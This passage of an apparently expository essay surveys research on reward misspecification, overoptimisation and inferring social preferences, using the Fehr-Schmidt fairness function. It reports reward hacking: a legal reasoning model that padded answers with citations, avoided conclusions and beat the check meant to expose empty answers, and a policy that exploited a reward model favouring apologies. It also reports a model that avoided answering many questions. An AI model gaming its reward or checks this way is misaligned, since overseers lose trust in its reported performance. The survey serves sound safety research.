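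Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, demanding ever higher scores eventually brings no gain in true value, because a very high score almost always comes from one enormous error. If the errors have light enough tails and there is no limit to how good an option can be, the true value grows without limit as the required score rises.

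Wealth and income have heavy tails, so errors in recording them may too, and the Fehr-Schmidt function does not dampen these errors. If someone is behind, overstating her payoff by a dollar raises her calculated utility by 1 + α, or $1.47 at the average human envy weight.

### Where the errors are

The size of an error matters less than which options it favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a model overrates every option by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that a model can mislead an optimiser despite a very low average error on past data, if its errors are concentrated in cases that were rare in that data. For social preferences, those cases could be divisions of money that no laboratory subject faced but an agent with real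 power could bring about.

Most of the evidence about overoptimisation comes from research on language models. Gao and colleagues (2023) found that training against a learned reward first improved a model's answers and then made them worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much additional preference data can delay this decline. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and then picked the best-scoring of up to 8,192 answers to each question.

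The best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40 percent. The simplest explanation is that the optimiser is choosing among random draws, as in the example with 100 plans, and each additional draw adds less. The judge was a model, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly human judgments would stop being useful.

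*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that was rewarded for surface features of expert writing and not penalised for failing to reach a conclusion. After training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon but avoided committing itself. Its reward score rose while its accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell. A fairness penalty can create a similar incentive to do nothing, as when the apple gatherers with a strong guilt term stopped eating.

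### Preferences or mistakes

An error in the weights can also come from misreading why people act as they do. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game rejects three dollars out of ten 20 percent of the time. Accepting is worth 3 − 4α to her and rejecting is worth 0. A standard model of noisy choice gives the probability that she rejects as

$$P(\text{reject}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(3 - 4\alpha)}}$$

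where k measures how reliably she picks the better option. A value of k = 1 implies that α is 0.40, while k = 0.5 implies that α is 0.06. The same rejections could come from a fairly envious person who chooses carefully or a hardly envious one who makes more mistakes.

Offering an even split could help to tell them apart, because the careful person would reject it 0.7 percent of the time and the careless one 7.6 percent. But this test works only if people are equally careless about every offer. If an even split is easy to recognise, a careless person may rarely get it wrong, and the researcher will mistake her for an envious one.

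Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. Someone who always divides money evenly may like equality and act on it, hate equality and always do the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing and divide money evenly out of habit. All three explanations fit everything she does, so we can't tell which is right by watching her for longer.

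Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity, because absurd accounts such as pure habit are among the simplest, and the account with the reward reversed is about as simple as the sensible one. A designer therefore has to assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want, and can't justify that assumption from behaviour alone.

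*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed a learner's inferences about what people value much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a nearby reward because she never considered a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she considered both will conclude that the distant reward is worth little more to her than the nearby one.

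A learner can also be wrong about what someone was able to choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a person who buys a product in flashy packaging when she has no way to judge the cheaper one. A learner that doesn't account for this infers that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, such an error leads the learner to infer the opposite of the true preference. Similarly, if a proposer in an ultimatum game offers two dollars because the rules allow no more, a learner that assumes he could have offered five would infer that he is selfish.

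### How much a wrong model of choice matters

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of human choice can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof places the error at exactly the actions the learner observes, which is unlikely in practice. The paper also shows that if the probability of each action varies with the reward in a suitably smooth way (strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model, so improving the model lowers this limit.

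Simulations with short-sighted and overconfident agents fitted this prediction. So did a test in which ten people played a spacecraft-landing game and the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The closer the learner's model was to how people really played, the better the learner located the pad.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the numerical distance between two rewards, which can be tiny even when the rewards rank every course of action in opposite order. They also doubt that the smoothness condition usually holds. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two rewards rank all courses of action identically. On this measure, an arbitrarily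 small mistake about how much people discount the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can produce an error of about 0.5, which means the two rewards have almost nothing in common.

These are worst cases among all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates might help, provided that the true reward is among them. The Fehr-Schmidt function restricts them severely, to two weights, and a single round of the ultimatum game involves no discounting. The warning therefore applies more to settings like Harvest, where an agent that leaves apples unpicked may be considerate or merely patient. But the restriction also makes the estimated weights sensitive to wrong assumptions about how noisy people's choices are. Skalse and Abate report that such mistakes are harmless because they only rescale the whole reward. The Fehr-Schmidt function can't be rescaled this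 way because it fixes the weight on a person's own payoff at 1, and in the ultimatum example the mistake changed the estimate of α from 0.40 to 0.06.

### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to estimate both at once. They studied three language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) in three social dilemmas: paying into a common fund, paying to avoid a shared loss, and harvesting a common resource. Each game had 500 scenarios, each lasting up to five rounds with a partner whose strategy the model knew. If X is the model's money, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment, its utility is proportional to

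$$w_1\big(X + a\,(Y - X)\big) + w_2\,E - w_3\,\lvert X - Y\rvert$$

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ apply to money, the environment and inequality, and a is the partner's share of the weight on money. The inequality term is the same for being ahead as for being behind, so it can't separate envy from guilt. Five other parameters describe how the model turns this utility into choices: how consistently it picks better actions, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat itself, and how often it chooses at random.

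Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 tests of preferences, ten of them established tests, including measures of social value orientation, and five that the researchers designed. Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted the partner's money about as much as their own in these tests, but gave it almost no weight in the games. A utility function fitted to the tests also predicted that the models would earn less for themselves in the final round of each game than they did. There was nothing left to plan for in that round, so poor planning can't explain the difference. A developer who took a reward from the tests would overestimate how much concern for others these models showed in the games.

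The researchers then wrote instructions for 24 characters with different priorities. The estimates broadly matched the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the tests, but the exact weights were less reliable. For the instruction to care only about the environment, a perfect match would be a weight of 1. The estimated weight was 0.99 in the shared-loss game but 0.42 in the common-resource game.

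Estimating preferences and mistakes together predicted new choices better than either assuming that the models followed their instructions perfectly or fitting preferences while assuming flawless planning. Estimates from one game also helped predict choices in the others. But Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from mistakes, because a small contribution could come from little concern for the partner or from short-sighted planning. Their starting assumptions favour careful planning unless there is evidence against it. Armstrong and Mindermann say a designer can't avoid assumptions of this kind.

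### When uncertainty about the weights disappears

A designer who knows that her estimates are uncertain might expect an agent to become more careful if she tells it so. With the Fehr-Schmidt function, that often doesn't happen. Let D be the average amount by which others are ahead of a person, counting those who aren't ahead as zero, and let A be the average amount by which she is ahead of them. If the uncertainty about the weights is independent of the outcomes, her expected utility is

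$$\mathbb{E}[U] = x - \mathbb{E}[\alpha]\,D - \mathbb{E}[\beta]\,A$$

Only the average weights affect the agent's choice. Suppose an agent decides whether to accept three dollars out of ten on someone's behalf, and her α is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Accepting is worth 3 if α is 0 and −1 if α is 1, for an average of 1, so the agent accepts, although there is a 50% chance that she would have refused. It would make the same choice if it knew that α was 0.5.

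Uncertainty matters again when other people's weights affect what happens. Suppose the agent instead proposes a split to this person and wants to keep as much as it can. If it treats her α as 0.5, it offers $2.50 and expects to keep $7.50. But she refuses half the time, so it keeps only $3.75 on average. If it offered a third of the money, she would accept in either case and it would keep $6.67.

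A small error in an average weight can also reverse the best decision. If an agent estimates a dictator's β as 0.51 when it is 0.49, it gives away half of his ten dollars. This lowers the dictator's utility by only 0.1, because he is nearly indifferent, but it changes the recipient's payoff by five dollars. The same problem arises for a planner when α + β is close to 1. If it overestimates the sum as 1.01, it will destroy a million dollars of the richest person's money for an apparent gain of 10,000, as long as that person stays the richest.

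### Staying close to a trusted policy

The most common protection is to limit how far training can move an agent from a policy that already behaves acceptably. Developers usually measure the change by KL divergence, which grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from the old policy's. Kwa and colleagues prove that this limit works when errors have light tails and are independent of true value. They also examined two reward models for language and found them broadly consistent with light tails.

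Limiting KL divergence from a trusted policy can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the trusted policy takes some action once in a million times, and an error gives that action a score of 10,000. If the agent takes it once in a thousand times instead, the average score rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. The limit therefore may not stop the agent from taking the overrated action a thousand times as often.

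A strict KL limit also rules out real improvements. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a limit of K allows an improvement of at most √(2K) standard deviations, so doubling the possible improvement requires quadrupling K. They recommend increasing K in line with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons.

### Preparing for the worst case

Another approach is to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) counts a reward as plausible if it has a given correlation with the proxy on the trusted policy's behaviour. One version also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, much like the Fehr-Schmidt function. In simulations that included traffic control, pandemic policy and language model training, the paper's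 methods had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalised distance from the trusted policy.

The designer has to guess the correlation. Liu and colleagues chose values ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for managing blood sugar. A guess that is too low makes the agent overcautious. The version with known features also lost some of its advantage when the true reward contained a feature that the proxy lacked. In the pandemic simulation, that feature was political cost. A fairness formula could similarly leave out merit or intention.

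For the Fehr-Schmidt function, a simple form of this caution can make things worse. Utility falls as either weight rises, so the least favourable case always combines the highest plausible α with the highest plausible β. The two weights add up to 1.04 at the top of the 95 percent ranges for the human averages, compared with 0.80 at the means. A planner that prepares for this case will therefore destroy money that it would have left alone if it had used the averages.

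The designer can avoid most of this by having the planner keep its largest possible loss small. If the weights are at the top of their ranges, sparing a dollar of the richest person's money lowers total utility by 0.04 compared with destroying it. If they are at the bottom, where they add up to 0.57, destroying the dollar lowers total utility by 0.43 compared with sparing it. The planner will therefore spare nearly all of the money.

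### Diminishing returns

A designer can also make very high scores count for less. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, trained a small language model on separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. They slightly adjusted harmlessness scores above a threshold and took their logarithm, and they doubled the penalty for scores below it. Under this rule, an error that produces a score of 1,000 adds only about 7 to the reward.

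Another language model judged the new model's answers less harmful than an ordinary model's in 75 percent of comparisons, and more helpful in 52 percent, excluding ties. Removing the flattening made the answers slightly more harmful and slightly more helpful. Removing the extra penalty for low scores did more damage, because the model then avoided answering many questions.

Flattening scores by taking their logarithm doesn't help when the agent chooses among guaranteed outcomes by a single score. The ranking stays the same, so an outcome that ranks first because the model overrates it still gets chosen. Flattening helps when the agent weighs several scores against each other or considers gambles, because it stops one huge error from outweighing everything else. However, the agent then also gives less weight to large gains that are real.

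### Asking people again

An agent that is uncertain about the weights can benefit from asking the person before it acts. In the three-dollar example, an agent that learned the person's α would accept the offer if α was 0 and refuse it if α was 1. Her average utility would rise from 1 to 1.5, so asking is worth up to 50 cents to her. A designer can thus give an agent a reason to consult people even when uncertainty alone would not make it cautious.

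*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) notes that written comments contain much more information than a choice between two answers. Asking about the options the optimiser currently favours should also reveal more than asking about a random sample, since those are the options it is most likely to have overrated. Aouad and colleagues chose their comparisons in advance and left later research to test whether choosing them during training would avoid the slow growth they found.

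Some of this correction could be automatic. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. It proposes updating the reward model during training, using the language model's internal activity, which differed noticeably when the language model was exploiting such an error. But an automatic check can become another target, as in the legal experiment, where the model also learned to do well on the score intended to expose empty answers. *Better Call Reward* warns that human evaluators who rely on the same surface signs are just as vulnerable. Human correction also takes people's time, and it may come too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.
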